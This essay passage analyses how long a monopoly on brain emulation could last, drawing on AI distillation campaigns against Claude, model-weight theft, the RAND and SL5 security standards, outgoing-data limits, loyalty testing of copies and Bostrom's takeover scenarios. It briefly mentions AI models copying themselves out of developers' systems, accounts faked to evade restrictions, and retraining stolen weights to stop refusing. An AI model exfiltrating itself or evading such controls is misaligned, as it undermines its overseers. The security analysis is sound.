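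Anthropic's technical staff can count requests from suspicious accounts, but outsiders can't check who ran the accounts. Three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, support the accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They name six companies, five of which are also on Anthropic's list. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' AI strategy and say it makes development significantly faster and cheaper.

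The Chinese government called the claims "unfounded accusations" and said the whole industry uses distillation. It also threatened countermeasures if the United States used the allegations as a pretext to hold back Chinese AI, as Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports. In June, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026), by Chen and Zhang of the state newspaper Global Times, quoted Tian Feng, who used to run a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. He thought Anthropic wanted to "kick away the ladder" so that others could not catch up. Three months later, Anthropic accused several companies, including SenseTime. Alibaba had not replied to the newspaper when the article was published.

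Tom's Hardware mentions a claim that the American company Thinking Machines also used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data for one of its own. Kimi K2.5 is an open model, though, so using it is different from using false accounts to get around a ban.

None of this establishes how much the imitators gained. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures do not measure distillation's role in Chinese AI as a whole. The number of exchanges is a poor measure of the imitators' gain. Measuring it properly would require training the same model with and without Claude's answers and comparing the two.

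A rough calculation suggests that distillation cannot have replaced ordinary training. AI developers measure text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. If each of Alibaba's exchanges produced 1,000 tokens, the total was 151 billion. Alibaba said that it trained Qwen3, an older model, on about 36 trillion tokens, 240 times as many. Even at 10,000 tokens per exchange, Qwen3's training text would be 24 times as large. But developers add this kind of material late in training, when a small amount of good text can change a model's behaviour a lot. Most likely, a company must already be able to build a good model, which distillation then improves.

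According to Infobae, Anthropic says that Alibaba also had Claude help develop its internal training systems and research new model designs. This use matters more for emulation, because a rival could likewise hire emulated neuroscientists from the company with the monopoly and put them to work on its own emulation project. The rival would learn almost nothing about how their brains had been scanned, but it would have more good researchers. The company could refuse to serve rivals, but the Chinese companies used false accounts to evade Anthropic's regional restrictions.

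### Would anyone know if a leading model had been stolen?

In the closest recent case, a test in September 2026, researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used Claude to break into OpenAI and reached its private code, according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026). Private code is more like emulation software than like a saved emulation.

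No theft has been confirmed, but that is fairly weak evidence that none has happened. If a company sold access to a stolen model, people might recognise it from the style of its answers, as they did with miqu. But an intelligence service could run stolen weights in its own data centre for years without outsiders noticing, and a developer that discovered the theft might prefer not to announce it.

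The distillation campaigns suggest that the companies behind them lacked Claude's weights. Anyone with the weights could run the model privately and collect as much of its reasoning as they liked, without opening thousands of accounts or disguising three million requests a day. A government might still have stolen the weights and not shared them with companies.

### How far behind are open models?

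The research group Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. In July the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests AI models, put two Chinese open models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting software weaknesses.

Researchers measure such a gap by counting the months from when a closed model reaches a certain score to when an open one matches it. If a closed model scores 80 in January and the first open model to score 80 appears in May, the gap is four months. In this report's terms, the gap is a lead rather than a monopoly, because several companies have closed models of similar ability.

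The four-month figure combines several things, so it isn't simply the time it takes to copy a leading AI model. Open developers have their own engineers and computers, and would make progress even if they never saw a competitor's product. They also read published research, and much of the basic design of today's language models comes from a paper that Google researchers published in 2017. Some developers also imitate closed models through distillation.

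A measured gap of four months isn't enough to work out how much time distillation saved Chinese companies. It saved them six months if they would otherwise have been ten months behind, but only one month if they would have been five months behind.

Factors other than copying also affect the gap between closed and open models. American restrictions on chip exports slow Chinese developers, which probably widens it. Closed developers sometimes use a model internally before releasing it, so the measured gap can understate their lead. If a company had used its January model privately since October, its real lead over the open model in May would be seven months rather than four.

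Theft would barely show up in these measurements, because a thief who kept a model's weights private would not change the gap. If someone stole a leading model and published its weights, the gap would immediately drop to zero, which has not happened.

### How well does the comparison hold?

A thief who steals model weights or a saved emulation gets the finished product, and LLaMA's leak shows how soon people can start using it. But several differences would make a stolen emulation harder to use than stolen weights.

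The first people to download LLaMA could run it easily because thousands of programmers already understood such models and the research on them was public. Brain emulation has only a few hundred specialists and a much smaller literature. Experienced engineers could probably work out how to run a set of unlabelled weights, but someone who stole a saved emulation without its software might be unable to run it for years. This difference may shrink, since anyone who gets close to emulating a human will have spent billions of dollars and trained many more specialists.

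A saved emulation may also be far larger than an AI model's weights. At 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes, it would be 10,000 to 20,000 times the size of the largest LLaMA and take much longer to send out of a building. It would need thousands of processors, whereas the smallest LLaMA ran on a laptop, so hobbyists would not be running it within two weeks. But AI models have grown. One with a trillion weights takes up two terabytes, and the hypothetical compact emulation would be half that size.

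Distillation works well on language models partly because their answers are the same kind of text they learned from. A rival who trained a language model on an emulated accountant's work would get only an imitation. The monopolist would be in more danger if it also sold recordings of the emulation's neurons, perhaps for medical research.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) includes a model's outputs among the things a developer must protect, because rivals could train their own models to imitate them. An emulation company could guard its emulated workers' ordinary output less strictly, but would have to protect any data from inside an emulated brain as strictly as the brain itself.

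AI models sometimes refuse requests, but a thief who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing. Doing the same to an unwilling emulation would be much harder.

An emulation might also want to leave. Thiergart and colleagues include AI models that try to copy themselves out of a developer's systems among the insider threats to guard against. An emulated person might know those systems well and could have ordinary human reasons to try, such as hating the work or never having agreed to it. Ding could take only documents about Google's technology, but an emulated engineer who escaped would take the technology itself, and a rival would not have to force someone who had come willingly.

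Stolen emulations should also keep their value much longer than stolen weights. If open models match a closed one after four months, a thief who needs six months to set up stolen weights would do better to wait and download an open model for free. Even a thief who could run the weights immediately would gain only about four months, unless the closed model had an ability, such as hacking, that open models had not matched. This may be one reason no such theft has come to light.

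Nobody would give away human emulations four months after the first one unless other projects were just as close to finishing. A new version of the emulation software might run emulated people faster, but an emulated engineer stolen in 2060 would still be a good engineer in 2070. A thief would therefore have more reason to steal an emulation than today's model weights, and could spend years planning the theft.

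## Could the holder prevent theft?

The most detailed plans for protecting files like these are for AI model weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research institute RAND, draws on interviews with 32 experts to define five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers each should usually stop. The table's measure for SL5 comes from a later standard, described below.

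| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and mass attacks aimed at nobody in particular | More than a password to log in |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, never on laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Few people with access, and software that lets them use the weights without copying them |
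| SL4 | Most operations by leading intelligence agencies, which can each run over 100 a year | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities | A network with no outside connection |

SL3 is the first level meant to stop someone like Linwei Ding. RAND warns that insiders are one of the biggest risks to a company at SL2. From SL3 upwards, a company should assume that the attacker has unexpected access or knowledge, so it needs two independent layers of defence.

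AI companies do not announce which level they have reached. *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated that most leading companies were just finishing SL2 and moving on to SL3.

The draft SL5 standard that Thiergart and colleagues published in March 2026 is much more demanding. It assumes an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 people whose skills are years ahead of anything public, working for years with up to $1 billion. The weights must stay in shielded rooms that normally have no windows and never contain a wireless device. Nobody may work there alone, and the computers holding the weights may run only programs that staff have tested and signed. The draft leaves open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without a government's help.

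The standard is meant to let a company move to SL5 within six months of deciding to, by 2028 or 2029. That is possible only if the company has already built the facilities and ordered the hardware, which takes years. An emulation project that waited for its first success before building a secure facility would leave its files exposed just as they became valuable. It might also face thieves with more money than the standard was designed for. If Schons is right that the first emulation will cost tens of billions of dollars, a rival could spend $5 billion on stealing it and still spend far less than it would on developing its own.

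### A limit on outgoing data

For a file as large as a saved emulation, the most useful measure in the standard is a physical limit on how fast data can leave the vault. The holder sets the limit low enough that sending out the whole file would take impractically long. Because hardware enforces the limit, even a thief who controlled every computer inside could not send data faster.

The limit on outgoing data can't be too low, however, because the emulations' work has to leave by the same route. If W emulations each need to send r bytes a second, the limit must be at least W × r bytes a second. At that minimum, a thief who used the whole allowance to send a file of S bytes would need S ÷ (W × r) seconds. The defence therefore works better when the file is large compared with the amount of data the emulations need to send each second.

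The table shows the result for 1,000 emulations, each assumed to use 40 bits a second to communicate in writing, 16,000 for a voice call or 2 million for a video call. The file sizes are the low estimate for a saved emulation and the hypothetical compact version.

| How the emulations communicate | Time to send 1.3 petabytes | Time to send 1 terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 8,200 years | 6.3 years |
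| Voice calls | 21 years | 6 days |
| Video calls | 60 days | 67 minutes |

A real thief would need longer, because using the whole limit would block all legitimate work and somebody would notice. A thief using 1% of the limit would need 100 times as long as the table shows.

The holder would therefore want its emulations to send only text out of the vault. A computer outside could turn the text into speech and pictures for customers who wanted a face to talk to. Thiergart and colleagues suggest similar ways to reduce the output of AI models, such as removing a model's written reasoning and sending only the answer.

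More workers also require a higher limit. If 100,000 emulations wrote to their customers through one exit, a thief could send the compact file out through it in 23 days.

Compression weakens this defence. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found that thieves could compress language models' weights far more than developers normally do, which could cut the time needed to steal them from months to days. Nobody knows whether a saved emulation could be compressed as much. Under the SL5 standard, a developer needs other controls if its files are not much larger than the data it has to send out.

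Limits on outgoing data don't protect small secrets. The emulation software might fit on one disk, and the rules for learning might fit on a few pages. If the holder encrypts its backups, a thief who has copied one needs only the key, which fits on a slip of paper.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines the same problem in AI, where a valuable technique may be simple enough to explain in conversation. It identifies 44 ways such knowledge could get out. The experts consulted for the paper thought even weak attackers could often succeed by manipulating people or taking advantage of an employee who talked too freely.

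Their main remedy is to divide the knowledge so that nobody has all of it. At the highest security level, nobody may belong to more than one of the most secret groups, and staff can't work from home or travel freely and may have to live on site. The experts disagreed about whether this much protection was worth the lost productivity. An emulation project would probably lose more productivity than most, because its scanning, neuroscience and computing teams have to keep adjusting to one another's results. If the people who model neurons can't ask how the technicians preserved the tissue, they may spend months trying to explain a feature that the preservation chemicals caused.

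### One vault or many data centres?

An emulation kept at a single secure site is fairly easy to guard but can't do much work. At Schons's estimate of 20,000 GPUs per emulation, a site with half a million GPUs could run only 25 emulations. Running 1,000 would take 40 such sites.

If each site has a 1% chance of losing a copy in any year, independently of the others, a holder with one site has about a 10% chance of a theft within ten years. With 40 sites, the chance is 33% in the first year alone and 98% within ten. The 1% is invented, and real sites would share suppliers and software, so their risks would not be independent. But a thief needs only one copy and can choose the worst-guarded site.

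Cheaper computers would eventually let the holder run thousands of emulated people in one building. The holder would then have fewer places to guard, but all the emulations' work would have to leave through one exit, so the limit on outgoing data would have to be correspondingly higher.

Separate vaults suit emulations better than they suit AI training. The SL5 standard forbids network links between vaults at different sites, so anything too large for the limit has to travel on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues admit that this may make it impossible to train one model across several sites, because the computers need to exchange large amounts of data constantly. Emulated workers at different sites need to exchange only what colleagues in different offices do. The holder would have to ship disks only when it opened a site or distributed a newly trained worker.

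The risk of theft depends as much on how the holder makes money as on where it puts the computers. RAND treats securing a model that customers use over the internet as a different problem from securing one that another organisation runs on its own machines. A law firm that hires an emulated lawyer remotely receives contracts and advice, while the emulation stays on the holder's computers. If the firm buys a copy, the holder has to rely on the firm's locks, technicians and honesty. Meta and Mistral took the same risk with models that later leaked. The holder could hide a different mark in each customer's copy, but this would only help identify who had leaked it after the leak had happened.

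The holder would still lose some customers by selling only remote work. A defence ministry might refuse to send its secrets to a company's vault. Distance could also be a nuisance if emulations ran much faster than people. To an emulation running at 100 times human speed, a delay of a tenth of a second would feel like ten seconds, a long wait between moving a robot's arm and feeling what it touched.

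As a compromise, the holder could install a sealed computer at the customer's site, with chips that decrypt the emulation only inside themselves. The SL5 standard calls for such chips, but Thiergart and colleagues note that the makers of today's commercial chips do not claim to protect them against physical attack. A dishonest customer could spend years trying to open the machine.

### Can copies be more loyal than employees?

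Even a well-designed vault needs people to run it, and some of them may want to steal or leak what it holds. Nick Bostrom notes in *Superintelligence* that an AI whose parts are perfectly loyal has no disgruntled employees for a rival to bribe. A project that used emulations for most of its work might gain some of the same advantage, because emulated staff could live inside the vault and never meet competitors.

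The parts of Bostrom's AI have no interests of their own, whereas an emulated engineer is a person who works for somebody else. A thousand copies of her might trust one another completely and agree about nearly everything, including that the company treats them badly. The comparison with Bostrom's AI is closest if the project's owner emulates himself and employs only his own copies. Even then, the copies might object to the original keeping all the money.

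Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, explains how a project could make its copies more reliable. It would test copies of a person with psychological examinations and staged situations, and inspect their internal states for signs of disloyalty. It would then save a version that had passed and make its workers from that. Because people change with experience, each worker would agree to be deleted after a short time and replaced by a fresh copy of the saved version.

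The saved version should not change. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* notes that digital error correction could preserve stored minds almost perfectly, so a project could return to the approved version decades later. Error correction does not stop a running copy from changing its mind.

The difficulty is finding people who accept deletion. Shulman cites a survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys someone's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Over a third believed or leaned towards believing that the person survives, and slightly fewer that the person dies. Someone who thinks the person survives might regard deletion at the end of the day as forgetting the day. A worker who came to regard it as death would have a strong reason to escape, and so would every other copy who followed the same reasoning.

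Deletion could also protect secrets. Shulman imagines countries inspecting one another without spying by using emulated inspectors who regularly return to an earlier saved state, so that they forget what they have seen. An emulation project could similarly give one copy the key to an encrypted backup, have them repair the file and then delete that copy, whereas a human technician would still remember the key.

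Shulman also thinks the incentive to pirate emulations would be "unprecedently great", because labour would be a much larger part of a business's costs than any software is today. Piracy would also make it hard to recover the cost of training, since people would keep copying an emulated accountant, for example, until an accountant's wages barely covered the cost of the computers. Patents and copyright might help, but Shulman expects them to be difficult to apply to people. Copies with stable, shared values could instead agree to limit their own numbers, without needing a court to enforce the agreement.

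That would prevent loyal emulations from undercutting their own group, but a thief who had the file could still easily copy it. Loyalty would then help only if the stolen copies refused to work, and a thief has several ways to wear down a refusal.

The economist Robin Hanson disputes much of Shulman's argument in his Overcoming Bias post *Shulman On Superorgs*. He thinks property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of the benefits Shulman expects from shared values, and more cheaply. Before being copied, a person could agree that each copy would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer pay for its computer. Emulations would need property rights anyway, to stop copies of other people from robbing or enslaving them. Once a legal system enforced those rights, it would cost little to apply them among copies of the same person.

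Property rights would help the holder against a customer who made extra copies and had assets a court could seize, but much less against a foreign government. Even at home, the law is slow. A judge sentenced Ding more than three years after he had finished copying Google's files, and no sentence could undo any disclosure of their contents. Hanson was discussing an economy with many competing emulations, where most disputes would be between parties under the same law, but a monopolist's most dangerous enemies might be outside its country's legal system.

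His other objection, that uniform copies are less productive, is a bigger problem for the holder. If every worker starts again from the same state, none can build up years of experience in one job. The best all-round worker may be worse at each task than a specialist, and there may be no way to merge what different specialists have learned into one mind. The holder could save new versions as its workers learned, but would then have to test each version's loyalty.

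### When every guard is the same person

Copies of a trustworthy person would fall for the same tricks as the original. This is an inference from ordinary security practice, which tries to avoid relying on identical parts. For instance, the SL5 standard requires two encryption devices from different manufacturers on every link between sites, so that a flaw in one does not expose the data.

Whether identical guards are worse than different ones depends on how many of them a thief has to fool. If fooling one is enough, copies are much safer. Suppose a lie has a 1% chance of fooling any given person, and the thief tries it on 1,000 people who all know a password. If they are different people, somebody will almost certainly give the password away. If they are copies of one person in the same state, the chance of that is only 1%, because they will all respond the same way.

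The result is the opposite if two guards have to approve every transfer. The lie has a 1 in 10,000 chance of fooling two different people, but a 1 in 100 chance of fooling two copies of the same person, so the second copy adds no protection. A sensible holder would therefore give its passwords to copies of one very well-tested person and have different people approve its transfers.

All this assumes that the thief has one lie and one chance to use it. A thief with a copy of the guard could practise on it. Christiano (2021), in *Secure homes for digital people*, points out that an attacker could save a digital person's state and try a billion inputs until one got the desired response. His concern is the safety of the person under attack, but a lie that worked on one copy would probably work on another in the same state. The original 1% would then be of little use, because the thief would arrive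 with a lie that had already worked on a copy.

A thief who can freely run a stolen copy may already have what they wanted. Practising on a stolen copy matters more to a thief who wants something else, such as the emulation software, a newer version of the worker or a copy of a more useful person. Someone who has bought a copy in a sealed machine might also practise on it.

Even an ordinary customer could get some practice at bribing an emulated worker. If the holder starts a fresh copy for every job, a rival can hire the same person repeatedly and try a different bribe each time. Replacing the worker daily is supposed to preserve loyalty, but it also erases the worker's memory of yesterday's bribe. The holder would have to record such attempts and warn the next copy. RAND recommends limiting how much any one account can use a model, but a rival could open more accounts, as the Chinese AI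 companies did with Claude.

The holder has some ways to make practicing on copies of its guards less useful to a thief. It could keep those copies out of the workforce, so that no customer met one, and it could let the guards go on learning. A guard with two more years of experience than the thief's copy might have heard of a trick that worked on the copy, or might be in a different mood. But as the guards change, the holder can rely less on the tests they passed.

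### Files that a thief could not read

Christiano suggests a way to protect digital people even after someone has stolen their code. He wants to stop kidnappers from running thousands of copies of them in horrible conditions. The protection would also make stolen emulations much less useful to a competitor.

In the first part of *Secure homes for digital people*, programmers write a virtual home for the person. The person controls everything in it, decides which messages to hear and can pause for as long as they like. The programmers then apply a cryptographic technique called indistinguishability obfuscation. Roughly speaking, it rewrites a program so that it still works but nobody can learn its secrets by reading the code. Finally, the programmers destroy any unprotected copies.

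An emulation calculates one state of the brain after another, so its stored state also needs protection. Christiano gives the obfuscated program a hidden key. In the notation used earlier, anyone who steals the files sees only an encrypted and signed version of the brain's state x. At each step, the program does the following:

1. It checks the signature on x, to make sure that nobody has altered it.
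2. It decrypts x with the hidden key.
3. It calculates the next state from x and the input I.
4. It encrypts and signs the new state, and sends out whatever the person wants to say.

A thief who changed a few synapses to make the person more obedient would invalidate the signature, and the program would reject the altered state. The thief also couldn't force the person to see or hear anything, because the home would control the person's senses. But the thief could still run many copies, restart them from an earlier state or shut them down.

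The second part is meant to prevent unauthorised copies and restarts. A small tamper-resistant chip numbers and signs every input, and the emulation refuses any input whose number is out of order. If someone restored the emulation to yesterday's state, it would refuse new inputs because the chip's numbering would be ahead of what it expected. Making another copy would require the person's permission and another chip. Christiano also sketches a version that replaces the trusted chip with a small quantum computer. He gives this idea at least an 85% chance of working, though it needs more research.

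A trusted outsider could do the chip's job by signing each input over a network. A company with a monopoly might adapt this by letting only its own server sign. A thief who stole every saved emulation then couldn't run any of them without also stealing the server's key. This wouldn't protect brain scans or ordinary copies of the emulation software, which a thief could use to build new, unprotected people. The company would need both during development, so it couldn't encrypt everything from the start.

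The main obstacle is speed. In 2021 Christiano thought that obfuscation would slow a program by something like ten billion times, so one second of thought would take over 300 years. He expects further research to reduce the slowdown. Most of the calculation could use a faster form of encryption, which he guesses might eventually slow it by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Only a small program that checked the results would then need to be obfuscated. With other improvements, he wouldn't be surprised if the total slowdown fell to a factor of two, but he also finds factors of ten or 10,000 quite plausible.

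Within that range, a factor of two would raise the earlier low estimate for running one emulation from $13,500 to $27,000 an hour, which a profitable monopolist might accept. A factor of 10,000 would raise it to $135 million an hour. Christiano expects the protection to become affordable for some digital people eventually, but thinks most will probably never have it.

This protection could fail if someone broke the cryptography, or found a flaw in the virtual home by sending it trillions of malicious messages. An attacker might even persuade the emulated person to hand over their own code, especially if the attacker could restart them after each failed attempt. Christiano suggests that people might choose not to have access to their own code for this reason.

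A holder would find it hard to combine this protection with Shulman's methods. If the holder can't read a worker's mind, restart them or copy them without permission, it can't check their loyalty or replace them every evening. It could test a worker first and encrypt them afterwards, but it would then have to trust them for as long as they ran. It could instead keep a master key that allowed all of this, but a thief would then try to steal the key.

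## How long would the monopoly last, and how long would the lead last?

Better defences make theft less likely in any given year, but they don't stop a rival that is close to developing brain emulation on its own. The length of a monopoly therefore depends partly on whether rivals tend to catch up with the leading project or fall further behind.

### Do followers catch up?

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) accepts that imitation helps followers, and that a leader is an obvious target for taxes, antitrust law or seizure by its own government. But he thinks a project with a large enough lead can keep it. By the time rivals understand one of the leader's inventions, the leader may have moved to a more advanced system, and its newer inventions may not work on the rivals' older system. A strong leader might also be able to stop its own leaks or sabotage other projects.

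Suppose the holder's emulated engineers redesign the brain model every month to suit processors that they also design. A rival who learned of last month's improvement would lack both the processors and the earlier redesigns. But someone who stole a complete emulation and its software could use the improvements without understanding them. Bostrom's argument is therefore stronger for a rival who picks up ideas one at a time than for one who steals the whole system.

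Paul Christiano disagreed in his guest contribution to KatjaGrace's reading group on the book. He observed that new technologies normally spread around the world, or at least through an alliance in wartime, and that bigger groups overtake small ones. A small group with better tools still does less research than everyone else combined, unless the tools are good enough to make up for its size. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. If it became only 1,000 times as productive, it would still be smaller than the world's armed forces.

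An emulation project would probably start out larger. If it had spent $20 billion, it would need to grow 500-fold to match the size of Christiano's team. But the first emulations might not raise productivity. At Schons's estimate of 20,000 GPUs per emulation and $3 per GPU-hour, an emulated engineer would cost $60,000 an hour. If computing became ten times cheaper every 4.8 years, the engineer would still cost about $17,000 an hour after 2.7 years. A holder that relied on cheaper hardware could lose its monopoly before its emulated workers were worth running. To gain much from the monopoly, it would have to make the software far more efficient.

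One reader objected that a leader doesn't need half the world's output, because controlling the right part, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, might be enough. Christiano replied that governments were more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than to lose their own to it. But he allowed that if AI research suddenly became the most valuable thing in the world, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might end up with 90%. He considered this unlikely, especially if people saw it coming.

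AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* defends Bostrom's conclusion even if progress is gradual. It concedes that no single country got far enough ahead during the Industrial Revolution, because several leading nations always kept one another in check. But comparing a leader's research with everyone else's can understate the leader's advantage. If other groups publish and the leader does not, the leader can use their discoveries as well as its own and stay ahead while doing only a small part of the world's research. This advantage would shrink once rivals realised they were in a race and stopped publishing.

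Hanson and Shulman had a similar disagreement about emulation in 2008. Hanson expected dozens of groups to try once an attempt with a 1% chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. He could not imagine many different ways to emulate a brain, so he thought few rivals would have to start again when one project succeeded. He doubted the first project would be much more than a year ahead. Shulman replied that once running an emulated engineer cost less than hiring a human one, the leader could put thousands or millions of copies of its best people to work while its rivals were still recruiting. He also expected a government to take over the project and give it a large share of the country's data centres.

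The length of the lead depends heavily on how much an attempt costs. If Schons is right that a first emulation will cost tens of billions of dollars, there might be three or four serious projects rather than dozens, and a gap of several years between the first two to succeed would not be surprising. But projects that large are hard to hide, and a government that saw a rival's project making progress could increase funding for its own.

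Rivals could also sabotage the leader. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a system of deterrence in which states sabotage any rival that makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI. Similar sabotage against the holder of an emulation would shorten its lead but not necessarily end its monopoly, because damaging the holder's data centre would not give the attacker an emulation.

### Would a rival with the code still need months?

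Bostrom writes that if two projects take different approaches, the one with the worse approach may need many months to switch, even if it can watch the leader closely. A reader in KatjaGrace's group took this to mean that the rival had the leader's code, and asked why it couldn't just run that code. Another reader questioned that interpretation, and the first agreed that Bostrom might have meant something less than access to the code.

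A rival that only watched the monopoly holder might learn that it used 50-nanometre slices and tracked a hundred chemicals in each cell. The rival would still have to build the microscopes, find the rules for each type of neuron and write the software. A rival that had the software and a saved emulation would only have to set them up, which could take days if it had suitable computers. Bostrom's "many months" is a reasonable guess for an observer that is nearly ready, but it could be much too long for a well-equipped thief.

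### A simple model of the monopoly

The effects of theft, leakage and independent development can be combined in one formula. Suppose that rivals succeed by route i at random, at an average rate of r_i times a year, and that after each success they need a set-up time of s_i years before they have a useful emulation. The chance that the monopoly survives to time t is then

exp(−sum of r_i × max(0, t − s_i)).

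The formula works because a theft can end the monopoly by time t only if it happened at least s years earlier. During the first t − s years, thieves succeed r × (t − s) times on average, and for random events of this kind the chance of no successes is exp(−r × (t − s)). If the routes are independent, the chance that all have failed is the product of their separate chances, so the exponents add.

In an invented example, theft has a rate of 0.3 per year, leakage 0.1 and independent development 0.2, and each has a set-up time of one year. A rate of 0.3 means an average of three successful thefts every ten years, or a 26% chance of at least one in any year. Independent development includes reverse engineering, and a rival whose research succeeds still needs a year to scan somebody and get the emulation working.

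The monopoly is safe for the first year. After that, the combined rate is 0.6 a year, so the monopoly lasts another 1 ÷ 0.6 = 1.7 years on average, or 2.7 years in total. It has an even chance of ending within 2.2 years, a 16% chance of outlasting the 49 months of the American nuclear monopoly, and less than a 0.5% chance of lasting ten years.

The table changes one thing at a time and leaves everything else as in the example.

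| Change | Mean length of monopoly |
|---|---|
| None | 2.7 years |
| No theft | 4.3 years |
| Theft twice as frequent | 2.1 years |
| No leakage | 3.0 years |
| No independent development | 3.5 years |
| Independent development five times as frequent | 1.7 years |
| Thief's set-up time of three months | 2.3 years |
| Thief's set-up time of five years | 3.8 years |

A thief who needs five years to set up hardly affects the monopoly, because somebody else will probably have ended it by then. Slowing thieves down can therefore be nearly as good as stopping them. For example, the holder could make its software depend on special chips, even if it couldn't keep the files from being copied.

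Preventing theft extends the monopoly more when competitors are less likely to get the technology by other routes. If independent development had a rate of 1.0, perfect security against theft would add only about two months. If leakage and independent development each had a rate of 0.02, it would extend the monopoly's mean length from 3.9 years to 26. A project with no serious competitors therefore has far more to gain from strong security than one in a close race, but the lack of competition may also make it the least likely to invest in security.

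### Why the routes are not independent

The same condition often makes several routes easier. A project with careless staff is more exposed to both theft and leaks. A rival with good neuroscientists is more likely to succeed independently and can also set up a stolen emulation faster. Security can make one route harder and another easier, because a holder that shares nothing may prevent leaks but prompt specialists to join its rivals.

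A rival can also combine the routes. Stolen notes on how synapses change during learning might not be enough to run an emulation, but they could save a competing laboratory ten years of experiments. In the formula, this theft would count as a failure, even though it would make independent development much more likely.

Connections like these can make very long monopolies more likely than the formula implies. Suppose the total rate is equally likely to be 0.2, because security is good and rivals are weak, or 1.0, because security is poor and rivals are strong. The average rate is still 0.6, but the mean length of the monopoly rises from 2.7 to 4.0 years, and the chance that it lasts more than ten years rises from under 0.5% to about 8%. Someone unsure about the rates should therefore be less confident of a short monopoly than the single example suggests.

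The rates would also change over time. Few people would try to steal an emulation they thought was impossible, but many might try after watching an emulated engineer at work. Independent research builds on itself, so a rival who has worked for five years is closer to success than one who has just started. Assuming a constant rate ignores these changes, so it overstates the chance that a rival succeeds early and understates the chance that one succeeds late.

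The guaranteed first year is also unrealistic, because it depends on nobody stealing anything until the holder's first emulation works. Soviet spies were reporting on the atomic bomb years before the Trinity test. A thief who already had the nearly finished software might run an emulation within weeks of the holder.

### How far behind would a thief be?

A thief who gets a stolen emulation running ends the monopoly but starts out behind. The developer's remaining lead is the age of the stolen version when the thief took it, plus the time the thief needed to set it up.

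Suppose the holder makes a backup in December 2061 and a thief copies it in March 2062. If the thief needs nine months to set it up, the copy starts running in December 2062, when it is a year out of date. The monopoly ends then, but the holder still has a one-year lead.

How the lead changes after that depends on how quickly each side improves its software. If the thief improves at the holder's pace, the lead stays at a year. If the thief improves at half that pace, then by December 2064 its emulations will be as good as the holder's were in December 2062, and the lead will have grown to two years. A thief who can't improve the software at all falls another year behind each year.

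A spy who still had access could steal again. If the thief took a three-month-old backup every March and needed nine months each time to get it running, its software would be between one and two years out of date, even if the thief's own engineers never improved anything. Until the holder caught the spy, its lead would not grow beyond two years, however good its research was.

The holder's lead in software can also differ from its lead in work done. A thief with the current version and 1% of the holder's computers could run emulated workers just as good as the holder's, but only 1% as many. A state that stole an older, less efficient version but owned more data centres might get more work done than the holder.

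### What is a six-month lead worth?

The value of a lead depends on how fast the technology improves. If the useful work a project's emulations can do doubles every d months, a leader L months ahead can do 2^(L/d) times as much as a rival on the same path.

| Lead | Doubling every month | Doubling every three months | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2 times | 1.3 times | 1.06 times |
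| 6 months | 64 times | 4 times | 1.4 times |
| 1 year | 4,096 times | 16 times | 2 times |
| 2 years | 17 million times | 256 times | 4 times |

Doubling every month would be extraordinarily fast, but Hanson's book *The Age of Em* describes a world run by emulations in which the economy may double every few weeks. That economy is mature, with many emulated workers and automated factories. A single project in its first few months would be limited to the chips it could buy or its government could seize, so most of its early growth would have to come from running emulations more efficiently.

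Shulman's 2008 argument included a simple way to think about this. Let s be the research done so far, measured in researcher-years, h the amount of hardware, and e(s) the number of emulated researchers that each unit of hardware can support. The research then grows at the rate

ds/dt = h × e(s).

Whether this growth speeds up depends on how much harder each improvement is than the last. If each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much research as the one before, the doublings come at regular intervals, because the workforce has doubled too. Progress slows down if each doubling takes three times as much research as the last, and speeds up if it takes one and a half times as much.

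Nobody knows which of these is right for emulation. Hanson expected projects to easily find savings of several powers of ten and then struggle to find more. If he is right, a lead could be worth a great deal for a short time. Suppose each project's efficiency doubles every month for ten months, a roughly thousandfold gain, and then stops improving. A leader with a six-month head start would be 64 times as efficient as its rival after ten months, eight times as efficient after 13 months, and no more efficient after 16. To keep its advantage, the leader would have to use those few months to gain something its rival couldn't later match, such as control of the chip supply.

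Bostrom gives an example of how even a short lead could be enough. Suppose an AI needs a year to go from human ability to far beyond it. People do most of the work of improving it for the first nine months. It then reaches what Bostrom calls the crossover, where it contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else put together, and needs only three more months. If a rival follows the same path six months behind, the leader finishes in month 12, three months before the rival reaches the crossover.

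A theft could change this completely if the thief could set the system up quickly. Someone who stole the leading system in month 11 and needed a month to set it up would be only one month behind when the leader finished. A thief who needed a year would start in month 23, when the leader would have been far beyond human ability for 11 months.

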